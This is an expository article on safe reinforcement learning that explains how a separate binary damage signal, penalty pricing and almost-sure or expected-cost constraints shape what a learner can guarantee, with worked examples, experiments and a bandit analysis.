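# Adding a damage signal to reinforcement learning: how a separate safety channel works and what it can guarantee

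## What the learner is told: rewards, constraints and damage

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns by trial and error. The learner takes an action, its situation changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Researchers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models. In its basic form, the reward has to account for everything the designers care about, including the accidents they want to prevent.

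Safe reinforcement learning studies learners that must respect constraints while they pursue reward. For example, a robot must not hit the wall, and a treatment must not send a patient's blood sugar out of range. One approach gives the learner, along with the reward, a yes-or-no signal after each action that indicates whether the action did damage. How much this signal adds depends on how well the learner can do with reward alone.

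### Learning from reward

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (such as a robot's position and speed), a set of actions, and, for each state s and action a, the probabilities of every possible next state s′ and reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there. If the past matters, as when a battery drains, the designer has to include the relevant part of it (the remaining charge) in the state.

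A policy is the rule by which the learner chooses an action in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each collects, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. This sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, is the discounted return. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the first step and as 8.1 on the third. Because the return depends partly on chance, the aim is to maximize its expected value.

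The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards. If that later policy is the best one available, the table of Q values is all the learner needs: in each state it picks the action with the highest entry. Q-learning is a way of filling in the table from experience. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, and an account from Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, stresses that it learns control without modelling the transition probabilities or the expected rewards. Methods with this property are model-free. After each step the learner makes one correction:

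Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and η is a small step size. The bracketed term is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The update moves the old entry slightly towards this estimate.

With η = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and every entry starting at 0, the value of the last step rises from 0 to 1 the first time the learner reaches a goal worth 10. The second time it rises to 1.9, and with repetition it approaches 10. The step before it earns no reward, so its value stays at 0 until the last step has a value above 0. It then rises to 0.09, and in the long run approaches 9. Information about a reward moves back along the path one step at a time, and information about damage will have to do the same.

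Watkins and Peter Dayan's 1992 proof that Q-learning finds the best values requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. The usual method is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the learner picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest current value.

Random exploration makes safety harder to achieve. In *Assured RL*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) trained 1,000 standard Q-learners in a small maze with ε = 0.1. The shortest way to the goal runs through a narrow corridor in which two of the four possible moves hit a wall. Each collision carried a reward of minus infinity, but the learners still hit walls, because random moves are chosen without using the values in the table. If the draw is uniform over the four moves, exploration alone creates a 5 per cent chance of a collision at every step in the corridor, and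 about a 40 per cent chance of at least one collision over ten steps.

### A constraint without a formula

A designer can sometimes rule out bad moves in advance. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below its battery's charge until it reaches a charging station. If there is a known formula for energy use, software can compare the two numbers before the car sets off. The paper calls a constraint explicit if it has an expression that can be checked numerically. A constraint is implicit if the system is too complex for an accurate expression of that kind, so the learner has to learn how to check the constraint.

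"A constraint the learner cannot model directly" is the implicit case without known transition probabilities. The learner has no test for whether an action is allowed in a given state, and it cannot work out where the action is likely to lead. It finds out whether a step violated the constraint only after taking it. It then has the state it was in, the action it took, the state it arrived in, the reward, and a damage signal D, which is 1 if the step violated the constraint and 0 if it did not.

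A learner that finds out about damage only from reports of damage must cause some. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, make this their main argument for the opposite approach, in which the learner estimates how its surroundings behave and looks a few steps ahead before it acts. In their later paper with proofs, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), Castellano and Mallada also accept that unsafe events during training are unavoidable without a model, and they set out to limit how many occur. A damage signal on its own is therefore the wrong tool where even one accident is too many, unless the accidents can happen in a simulator or records of past accidents already exist.

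For a robot, the damage report can come from a collision sensor. In one experiment by Castellano and colleagues, a simulated robot steers around a square room with an obstacle in the middle, and D = 1 whenever it touches the obstacle or an outer wall. In medicine, the report could come from the patient's record. Thomas and colleagues count a spike in blood glucose among the violations that an engineer could name beforehand. A person can also supply the report. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a human supervisor labels states as reversible or irreversible, where an irreversible state is one the robot cannot get back from without help. Labelling every state would be tedious, so the method uses binary search. Once a run enters an irreversible state, it stays in irreversible states, so the supervisor can label the midpoint of the run, then the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on. About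 ten labels are enough to find the first irreversible state in a run of 1,000 steps.

The basic theory assumes that the damage signal D is always correct and arrives on the step that caused the damage. In practice, a bumper switch may stick, a nurse may write up the chart two hours later, or two people may label the same scene differently. A missed report delays learning. A false alarm can do more lasting harm, because a method that treats a single D = 1 as proof will permanently discard a good action. A late report may be attributed to an action that had nothing to do with the damage.

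### On average, or on every run

Even with a damage signal, the designer still has to decide how much damage is acceptable. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to specify this, two of which matter most here.

An expected-cost constraint limits damage on average. Each state and action has a cost c(s, a) between 0 and 1, and the policy must satisfy

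E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ ξ

where c₀, c₁, c₂ are the costs of successive steps, E stands for the average over runs, and ξ is the limit that the designer sets. (The discount factor for costs may differ from the one for rewards.) Wachi and colleagues describe this as one of the most popular formulations, and the reason they give is convenience: the cost adds up exactly as the reward does, so an algorithm can combine the two in one sum, with a multiplier that sets the price of cost.

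An almost-sure constraint has to hold with probability one. In its strictest form it requires

P( D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + … = 0 ) = 1

or in words, no damage on any run, apart from events of probability zero.

Suppose one delivery robot breaks one vase on one run in ten, and another breaks ten vases on one run in a hundred, with no other breakages. Without discounting, both average 0.1 vases a run, so both satisfy an expected-cost constraint with ξ = 0.1. The almost-sure constraint excludes both, along with a third robot that breaks a vase once in a million runs. Discounting makes the expected-cost constraint even looser, because with γ = 0.9 a vase broken on the fiftieth step adds less than 0.006 to the total.

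The almost-sure constraint can be too strict. If every action in the starting state carries some chance of damage, however small, then no policy is feasible, and the constraint provides no way to choose the least bad one. Most physical systems are arguably like this when examined closely enough. The constraint makes sense when the model is coarse enough that some actions carry no risk.

When the limit is zero, the two kinds of constraint are equivalent. D is never negative, so its expected total can be zero only if it is zero on every run, except for events of probability zero. Castellano and colleagues note that one could therefore apply the standard methods for expected costs to their strictest problem. They choose not to, because they want an algorithm that finds the unsafe actions in finite time.

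The chance constraint lies between the two and caps the probability that a run contains any damage. Wachi and colleagues point out that this probability is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on the average also limits the chance. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study with humanoid and aerial robots, uses this fact to build a constraint. For a run of T + 1 states and a tolerated probability δ of entering an unsafe one, it assigns a value of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. The total equals the number of unsafe states minus δ, so the expected number of unsafe states can be at most δ, and so can the probability of entering any. With a discount factor γ below 1, the probability can exceed δ by at most an amount proportional to δT(1 − γ), unless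 the designer tightens the constraint to compensate.

The recipe works in only one direction. A rule that held the average to 0.05 vases would exclude Robot B, even though it does damage on just 1 per cent of its runs.

### Harm that is not there yet

Thomas and colleagues use a driving example to distinguish two kinds of bad state. A safety violation is a state that the engineer has listed as unsafe, such as contact with a pedestrian. An irrecoverable state is not on the list, but every sequence of actions from it leads to one that is, as when a car is moving too fast to avoid a collision. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) makes the same distinction with a car approaching a kerb. When the car is close and moving fast, it has no safe options left, though it had plenty a kilometre away. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls a state "viable" if some policy can stay safe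 for ever from there.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters to a learner that depends on reports. A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. Braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If it brakes at once and a sensor reports every tenth of a second, the learner receives thirteen reports of D = 0 before one of D = 1. All thirteen are correct, but it was already too late to avoid the collision when the first arrived. The mistake was driving at that speed in that place, but the report of D = 1 is attached to braking hard, which was the best action left.

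An engineer can usually list the violations, but listing the irrecoverable states requires knowing how the system moves, and Thomas and colleagues do not assume that anyone knows this. They do assume that a violation follows an irrecoverable state within some fixed number of steps. For the car, that number comes from the time it takes to stop.

Their definition assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, so harm is either inevitable or avoidable. When outcomes are random, harm can also be uncertain but impossible for later choices to rule out. Under an almost-sure constraint, Castellano and colleagues count a state and action as unsafe if damage retains any probability above zero, however small, whatever the learner does afterwards.

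### The damage function

In October 2020, *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) argued that learning which actions are safe should be treated as a separate problem from learning which are best. Its setting was a row of slot machines that each gave 1 for a safe result and 0 for an unsafe one, and it called this number a return. The word "damage" came in December with *Assured RL*, which proposed adding to reinforcement learning "an additional signal, besides rewards", called a damage function. The learner uses this signal to work out which actions are feasible, stores the answer in a separate table (the barrier function), and looks for reward only among the feasible actions. The following year, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) described a "damage indicator" that takes the value 0 or 1.

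They wanted a second signal because, they wrote, constraints on an average are not satisfactory where safety is critical, and the usual methods satisfy such constraints only approximately or only in the limit, with many violations along the way. In the 2021 paper with the proofs, Castellano and colleagues give another reason to expect a separate signal to do better. They argue that whether an action is safe is a yes-or-no question, and so is easier to settle than which action is best, which requires accurate estimates of how much each action is worth.

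By 2020, the constrained Markov decision process, in which the learner must keep the running total of a separate cost within bounds, was already decades old. A yes/no cost is a special case of it. The novelty was in combining a binary damage report, a constraint that must hold with probability one, and a table of forbidden actions that the learner builds without using the reward.

### The Ledge example

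A small invented problem helps compare the methods. A walker begins at Start and tries to reach Goal. The action "short" leads to Ledge, and "long" leads safely round to Goal in four steps. At Ledge, the walker can go "back" to Start or "forward", which usually reaches Goal but sometimes ends on Slope. On Slope, the walker falls whatever it does, and the fall is the damage.

| State | Action | What follows | Reward | D |
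|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | short | Ledge | 0 | 0 |
| Start | long | Goal, in four steps | 10 on arrival | 0 throughout |
| Ledge | forward | Goal, with probability 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| Ledge | forward | Slope, with probability 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ledge | back | Start | 0 | 0 |
| Slope | any | a fall | 0 | 1 |

The discount factor is 0.9. Slope is an irrecoverable state, as defined above, and the step onto it has D = 0. The learner starts with none of the information in the table and observes only the steps it takes.

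## Folding damage into the reward

A designer with a damage signal and an ordinary reinforcement learner can put the two together without changing the learner. After each step, the software computes

r − λD

and hands over the result as the reward. The multiplier λ is a price, in units of reward, for each damaging step, and the designer fixes it before training starts. The learner never receives D itself, so any algorithm that maximizes reward will run unchanged, Q-learning included.

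The mathematical question is whether some λ would make the best policy safe. In practice, the designer must also be able to find that λ, and the learner must be able to use it without falling many times. Much of the argument over single rewards comes from confusing the mathematical question with these practical ones.

### Setting the price of a fall

In the Ledge example, a walker that goes short and then forward reaches Goal on its second step with probability 0.9, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. With probability 0.1 it lands on Slope and falls on its third step, which costs 0.1 × 0.81 × λ = 0.081λ. The long way pays 10 on the fourth step, worth 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, and never leads to a fall. The long way is therefore the better choice when

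8.1 − 0.081λ < 7.29

that is, when λ is above 10.

Now suppose the walker slips only once in a hundred crossings. The short way is worth 8.91 − 0.0081λ, and λ has to exceed 200 to make the walker avoid it. That is twenty times the earlier threshold, because falls are a tenth as likely and the short way also yields more reward. A designer who kept λ = 50 because it worked on the first ledge would get a walker that always takes the short way and falls on one run in a hundred.

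A damage penalty λ large enough to keep the walker off the ledge may be too small to make it turn back once it is there, for example after a random exploratory move. With a slip probability of 0.1, going forward from Ledge is worth 9 − 0.09λ. Going back and taking the long way is worth 6.561, so the walker turns back only if λ is above 27.

| Chance of a slip | Long way beats short way from Start | "Back" beats "forward" at Ledge | Average crossings to the first slip |
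|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | λ > 10 | λ > 27 | 10 |
| 0.01 | λ > 200 | λ > 371 | 100 |
| 0.001 | λ > 2,100 | λ > 3,810 | 1,000 |

The right penalty λ depends on the slip probability, which a model-free learner does not know. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about penalties in general, since suitable values depend on unknown transition probabilities. The designer can try several values of λ, but each trial is a training run in which the agent can fall. A trial without falls proves little, because even with a slip probability of 0.01, fifty crossings pass without a slip about 60 per cent of the time.

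Making λ very large can stop the agent from going to Goal at all. Suppose the long way is not perfectly safe, and the walker falls on its last step once in 10,000 runs. The long way is then worth about 7.29 − 0.0000729λ. Once λ passes 100,000, every route to Goal has a negative value, and the best policy is to move back and forth between Start and Ledge forever, earning nothing. That is acceptable to a designer who wants zero damage, but one who set λ to a million as a precaution may well object, and will find out only after training.

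### What the learner does with the price

Q-learning has to carry the penalty back from the fall to the decision that led there, going forward from Ledge. The update for that decision uses the best entry at the next state. If the walker has two possible actions on Slope and has so far fallen after only one of them, the other still has its starting value of 0, so the best entry is 0. The update then treats a slip as a crossing that earned nothing. With a step size of 0.1, it lowers an entry of 10 for "forward" to 9, but that drop includes none of the penalty. The penalty can reach Ledge on the third slip at the earliest, after the walker has fallen once with each action. With one slip in a hundred crossings, the third comes after 300 crossings on average.

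Even then, the lesson may not last. Take λ = 400, which is above both thresholds for this ledge, with a constant step size of 0.1. Suppose that the entries for Slope have settled at −400 and that the entry for "forward" is close to 10 after a run of successes. One slip changes it to

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.9 × (−400) = −27

and the walker starts to avoid the ledge. It still crosses now and then, because exploration makes it, and each successful crossing closes a tenth of the gap between the entry and 10. After 29 successes in a row the entry is back above 8.1, the level at which the short way looks better than the long one. The chance of 29 crossings without a slip is about 75 per cent. So the walker will usually go back to the ledge, although the price is high enough on paper. A step size that shrinks over time would let the entry settle on its true average of 6.3, but the learner would then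 adjust more and more slowly to anything new.

The same forgetting helps, however, when a faulty sensor registers a fall that never happened, because the learner does not permanently discard the action and later exploratory tries correct the entry.

### A finite price is enough for zero damage

The defence of the single reward starts from a simple argument. Suppose a process has finitely many states and actions, and at least one policy never does damage. Let R₀ be that policy's expected discounted reward, and let G be the highest expected discounted reward any policy can earn when damage is not penalised.

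An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning that it picks one fixed action in each state. There are only finitely many of these. (With 20 states and 4 actions there are about a trillion, which is a lot but still finite.) Each deterministic policy that does any damage has some expected discounted damage above zero, and since the list is finite, it has a smallest such number. Call it m. A damaging deterministic policy is then worth at most G − λm. As soon as

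λ > (G − R₀) / m

each of them is worth less than the safe policy, so none of them can be the best. In the Ledge example G is 8.1, R₀ is 7.29 for the long way, and m is 0.081, which gives 10 again.

So in a finite problem, a large enough penalty can always enforce a rule of zero damage. The designer can't work out how large from this argument, because m depends on the unknown probabilities. If damage requires six one-in-ten events in a row, m can be a millionth or less. Discounting also shrinks m. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for damage on the fiftieth step has to be about 170 times as large as for damage on the first.

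The argument also requires a finite list of policies. Suppose a robot can choose any distance x between 0 and 1 to lean over an edge, earns x for doing so, and falls with probability x². The penalized value is x − λx², which is highest at x = 1/(2λ) once λ is above one half. However large λ is, the robot still leans out a little and falls with probability 1/(4λ²). Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) face this limit in *Sauté RL*, where states and actions are continuous. They want an infinite penalty once the learner has used up its allowance of damage, but they use a finite penalty n for computation. They prove that the optimal values for finite n converge to those for the infinite penalty as n grows, provided that costs are bounded, the set of actions is compact and the transitions vary continuously. A large n therefore only approximates the almost-sure problem.

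### When the limit is above zero

Now suppose the designer allows an average damage of at most 0.5 per step. There is one state and two actions. Action A brings a reward of 1 and damage of 1, and action B brings neither. The best policy chooses A half the time and gets an average reward of 0.5 per step.

No fixed price produces it. With a price λ, A is worth 1 − λ and B is worth 0. If λ is below 1, the learner always picks A and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it always picks B and earns nothing. At exactly λ = 1 the two are worth the same, and every policy is as good as every other, including the ones that break the limit. The right mixture is among them, but nothing in the reward points to it. (Had the limit been zero, B alone would have been correct, and any λ above 1 would have worked.)

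Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same thing in a patrol task. A robot moves between a base and two regions. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place. With a weighted reward, the robot spends half its time at the base if both regions have weights below 1. If one region's weight is above 1 and larger than the other's, the robot stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward.

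Their remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the robot is working, and to make the weights part of the state. During training, the learner practises with many different weights and learns what to do under each. In use, a simple rule raises the weight of any requirement that is falling behind and lowers the weight of any that is ahead. For the two-action example with a step size of 0.5, the rule is

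λ ← max(0, λ + 0.5 × (cost − 0.5))

With λ starting at 0, the learner picks A, and λ rises by 0.25 each time until it passes 1. Then B becomes the better choice, and picking it lowers λ by 0.25. From then on, the learner alternates between A and B (if it picks A when the two tie), and its average cost approaches 0.5. λ tracks how far the learner's accumulated cost exceeds its allowance.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages on a run satisfy the requirements with probability one, and that the expected reward comes within a small amount, proportional to the step size, of the best possible. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that each block of steps gives an unbiased estimate of the long-run average, and that some policy exceeds every requirement by some margin. In a simulation that required watching four regions for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the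 time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

"With probability one" refers here to the long-run average, so a run can contain a lot of damage early on and still qualify. The theorem also assumes that some policy does less damage than the limit allows. This excludes a limit of zero, the one case in which a suitable fixed penalty for damage is certain to exist. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also keeps a running record of the constraint in the state. Its adjustment to the reward stays bounded, unlike the infinite penalty of Sootla and colleagues, because the proof has to limit how large the learner's value estimates can get.

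### Can one number express a constraint?

These small examples belong to a larger dispute over whether a single reward can express every goal. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed what people now call the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in "Reward is enough", proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximization of reward. They listed weighted combinations of objectives among the things that one number can represent, and r − λD is such a combination. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, leaves the hypothesis open because its truth depends on what "goals and purposes" means. The papers that have tried to settle it differ mainly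 on that meaning.

Skalse and Abate note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) that if expressing a goal only means making one chosen policy optimal, a single reward is enough for any policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They call this "rather trivial". Their main results require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, including the bad ones, because training on a hard problem rarely ends at the best policy. They prove that, under this definition, a single reward can replace several only if the goal is a fixed weighted sum of them. A constraint with a threshold does not qualify outside degenerate cases, such as one where every policy already meets the threshold. The rule "least damage first, then most reward" does not qualify either, unless one of the two signals is redundant.

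The Ledge example shows how both this result and the finite-penalty argument can be true. Suppose one walker shuttles between Start and Ledge forever, which scores 0, and another takes the short way once in a thousand runs and the long way otherwise. With a slip probability of 0.1 and λ = 1,000, the second walker scores about 7.2, although the zero-damage rule ranks it below the shuttler because it sometimes falls. Raising λ does not fix this, because a walker that takes the short way rarely enough will still outscore the shuttler. The highest-scoring policy is the right one, but some of the policies below it are in the wrong order. A defender of the single reward can reply that once λ is above 10, taking the short way less often always raises the score, so further training pushes the policy in the right direction. The wrong order still matters if training stops early, or if the designer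 has to choose between two imperfect policies by their scores.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer state a task in looser ways, for instance as a set of acceptable policies. It assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies and a reward that depends only on the current step. Under these assumptions, some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward. For example, if a robot on a grid must keep moving in any one direction, no reward makes the four policies that do this better than all the rest. A reward can express zero damage, because a reward of −D gives 0 to every policy that never does damage and less to every other policy.

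Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. In a small grid world with a goal worth 1, a fire worth −1 and a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways, they named two very cautious policies as acceptable. Q-learning with the algorithm's reward soon settled on one of them, while the usual reward led to slightly different behaviour. But the algorithm needs a complete description of the environment. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but none that works in all of them, and conclude that the designer has to know exactly where the learner will operate. The ledges require less exact knowledge, since λ = 400 is enough for slip probabilities of both 0.1 and 0.01, but no λ is enough for every slip probability above zero.

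In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from the designer's preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a record of everything that happened. They prove that a reward for each step, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can reproduce these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity come from classical expected utility theory. The fifth axiom, which concerns time, requires that putting the same step in front of two histories scales the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

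Constraints can break these axioms. Szepesvári raised the problem in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), and Bowling and colleagues credit him with showing that one generally cannot turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one with a single reward. The independence axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference. If the average cost limit is 0.5, always choosing B, which earns 0, is better than always choosing A, which earns 1 but breaks the limit. When each is mixed half and half with B, the B option still earns 0, but the A option earns 0.5 and stays within the limit, so the preference reverses.

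A damage limit of zero conflicts with the continuity axiom. Let X be a safe run with a reward of 10, Y a safe run with a reward of 5, and Z a run with damage. Continuity requires some gamble between X and Z that is exactly as good as Y. Under a strict rule of no damage, no such gamble exists, because any chance of Z makes the gamble worse than Y, and X alone is better than Y. A large enough finite penalty still works in a finite process, though. The axiom covers every probability, but a finite process has a finite number of deterministic policies, so those that risk damage all do so with at least some minimum probability. The strict rule may also not reflect what the designer wants. People routinely accept tiny risks for modest gains, and a designer who would do the same has a finite penalty in mind, even if it is hard to put a number on it.

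Assigning a number to damage is hard. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper on the difficulty of putting "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the philosophical version of this objection, that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to deny that some goods are incomparable or have no common measure.

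The most direct critique of "Reward is enough" is *Scalar reward is not enough*, by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021). They agree that a single reward can account for some abilities, such as imitating and acquiring knowledge, but object that a weighted sum can never select certain compromises. Suppose three policies have rewards of 10, 4 and 0 and damage of 1, 0.5 and 0. The middle one beats the first only if λ is above 12, and beats the last only if λ is below 8, so no value of λ selects it. This matters less if the designer can randomize, because tossing a coin between the first and last policies gives the same average damage as the middle one and an average reward of 5. The limitation is more serious when nobody would randomize, as with a surgeon or a single expensive robot.

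Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a learner with separate signals can adapt at once when priorities change. The Ledge example supports this claim. A learner that has stored 8.1 for the reward of the short way and 0.081 for its damage can calculate the combined value for any λ. One that trained on the combined signal with λ = 5 has stored only 7.695 and cannot recover the two parts, even though the damage signal was available during training.

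Skalse and Abate add goals about what the learner could do, such as always being able to return to the starting state, even if it never does. They prove that a single reward usually cannot express such a goal. The notion of an irrecoverable state is similar because it also depends on what the learner could still do, even when nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Experiments with penalties

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, tested a penalty that does not end the run. A simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal in an arena 1.5 metres square, with one obstacle at a random position. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 10, and a collision brought a penalty of 10. In most experiments of this kind, a collision ends the run. Here the run and the penalties continued, to imitate lasting damage. A run ended only when the robot reached the goal or after 1,000 steps.

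They trained Soft Actor-Critic, a standard neural-network method, for five million steps with each of ten random seeds. It earned close to nothing and did not learn to reach the goal. The reason may be that the penalty for crossing the obstacle was too large. The robot moved 2 centimetres per step and the obstacle was 40 centimetres across, so driving straight through the middle took at least 20 steps and incurred a penalty of at least 200, while the reward for reaching the goal was only 10. An extra penalty for departing from the actions a safety filter would have chosen did not help.

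The robot learned to reach the goal when the filter replaced its unsafe actions during training, but it drove through the obstacle once the filter was switched off. It learned both to reach the goal and to avoid the obstacle when the filter's influence faded gradually.

Guerrier and colleagues take this as a sign that scalar rewards may not be sufficient, but their comparison gives only limited support for that conclusion. It includes no version with a smaller penalty and no version where a collision ends the run, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from the size of the penalty, its persistence or the rarity of the goal reward. The filter also used the obstacle's position and a model of the robot's motion, which is much more information than a damage signal provides.

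A different difficulty arises when the damage was coming anyway. Start the walker on Slope, and it falls whatever it does. A fixed price then takes λ from every policy alike and does not affect which is best. If software raises the price during training for as long as violations continue, unavoidable falls push it up without end, as Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker point out in *Do No Harm* (2024). They propose to charge the learner only for harm that it caused, roughly

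harm = max(0, violation under the learner's policy − violation under a default policy)

where the default is something sensible like braking hard, and the comparison replays the same random events for both.

They tried this on a simulated rover on a U-shaped track with uncertain grip, and on a truck parking its trailer. After training, they tested each policy from 20,000 random starts. The default policy could not guarantee safety from half of the rover's starts and 22 per cent of the truck's. In the table, "success" is the share of runs that reached the goal safely when the default policy could have stayed safe. "Harm" is the share in which the learner caused or worsened a violation.

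| What the constraint limited | Rover: success | Rover: harm | Truck: success | Truck: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average violation, training from safe starts only | 92% | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Average violation, no worse than the default | 96% | 6% | 79% | 23% |
| Size of the harm caused | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Probability of causing harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

The harm constraints did best in both tasks, but only slightly better than the next-best method. On the rover, limiting the chance of a violation gave 97 per cent success and 4 per cent harm. The published tables give one figure per method, with no spread across training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. All the methods adjusted their multipliers during training, so the results can help decide which violations to penalise, but not how high a fixed λ should be.

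The extra comparisons increased training time by 5 per cent for the rover and 25 per cent for the truck. Vaskov and colleagues could make them because they had a hand-written default policy and a simulator that replays the same random events. A model-free learner that receives only D has neither, so it cannot distinguish a fall it caused from one that was already going to happen.

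## Choosing among machines when some cause damage

A learner that keeps the damage signal separate from the reward can count how often each action has done damage and stop taking the worst ones. The drawback of learning this way is easiest to see in a problem with no states, where one choice doesn't change the results of later ones. Statisticians call this problem the multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines. In each round the learner plays one machine and sees the result.

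In the version that Castellano and colleagues analyse, the result of each pull is the damage signal D. Machine a does damage with a fixed probability μₐ on every pull, and D indicates the damage immediately, without the delay that complicates problems with states. The learner does not know μₐ. The designer sets a limit μ, and a machine is unsafe if μₐ is above μ.

Exposure is the number of times the learner has pulled an unsafe machine, whether or not damage followed. It measures the risk taken, which can be very different from the harm done. Fifty pulls of an unsafe machine count as an exposure of 50 even if none of them causes damage.

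### Zero tolerance

If the limit is zero, the learner can drop each machine the first time it does damage. A flawless machine never produces D = 1, so the learner never drops one by mistake.

Let N be the average number of pulls before the learner drops a machine with damage probability μₐ. The first pull always happens. With probability 1 − μₐ it does no damage, and the learner is back where it started. So

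N = 1 + (1 − μₐ)N

which gives N = 1/μₐ. A machine that does damage once in a hundred pulls lasts 100 pulls on average. The spread is wide, though: half of such machines are gone after 69 pulls, and about 5 per cent are still in use after 298.

The sum of 1/μₐ over all unsafe machines is an upper bound on expected exposure. Most of this bound comes from the machines that do damage least often. A machine that does damage on half its pulls adds 2 pulls to the bound, and one that does damage once in a million pulls adds a million, even though the learner drops either machine after it does damage once.

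This bound holds however the learner chooses among the remaining machines, so an ordinary reward-seeking algorithm could do the choosing. Finding every unsafe machine is another matter, because the learner has to keep trying them all. Suppose that it picks uniformly among the machines it has not dropped, that M of the K machines are unsafe, and that each of those does damage with probability at least μ_low. Then the expected number of rounds until it has found them all is at most

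(1/μ_low) × [ K/M + (K − 1)/(M − 1) + … + (K − M + 1)/1 ]

With ten machines, two of which each do damage 1 per cent of the time, finding the first unsafe machine takes 500 rounds on average and finding the second takes another 900. The last unsafe machine takes longest to find because a larger share of the rounds then goes to safe ones. If the learner pulls some machines more often than others but still gives each remaining machine at least half an equal share of the pulls, the bound doubles.

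Castellano and colleagues then simplify the bracket to M + (K − M) log(M + 1), but this step of their proof contains a slip. The logarithm is smaller than the sum it replaces, so the simplified formula gives 1,079 rounds in this example, while the longer, correct formula gives the true average of 1,400.

### A limit above zero

Many designers can accept a machine that occasionally does damage. Once the limit is above zero, a single D = 1 doesn't prove that a machine exceeds it, and the learner has to judge whether the machine has done damage too often for luck to explain. Castellano and colleagues use a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test is sequential because the learner checks the evidence after every pull instead of fixing the number of pulls in advance.

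The test compares two possible damage rates for each machine, the limit μ and the lower rate μ − ε, where ε is the slack. The learner keeps a score for each machine, equal to the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the machine's record is at rate μ than at rate μ − ε. The score starts at 0. Each pull with damage adds log(μ/(μ − ε)), and each pull without damage subtracts log((1 − μ + ε)/(1 − μ)). When the score reaches log(1/α), the learner drops the machine.

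The designer chooses α, which caps the chance of wrongly dropping a machine whose damage rate is μ − ε or less. The cap holds because every record that triggers a drop is at least 1/α times as likely at the rate μ as at the rate μ − ε. The probabilities of these records add up to at most 1 at the rate μ, so they add up to at most α at the rate μ − ε. For machines with lower rates, the chance is smaller still. An unsafe machine's score rises on average, so the learner eventually drops it with probability one.

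With a limit of 0.1, a slack of 0.05 and α = 0.01, a damaging pull adds 0.693 to a machine's score, a safe pull subtracts 0.054, and the learner drops the machine when its score reaches 4.605. About thirteen safe pulls offset one damaging pull, and the learner drops a new machine if its first seven pulls all do damage. After n pulls, the learner drops any machine that has done damage more than about 6.2 + 0.072n times, which means at least 14 times in the first 100 pulls.

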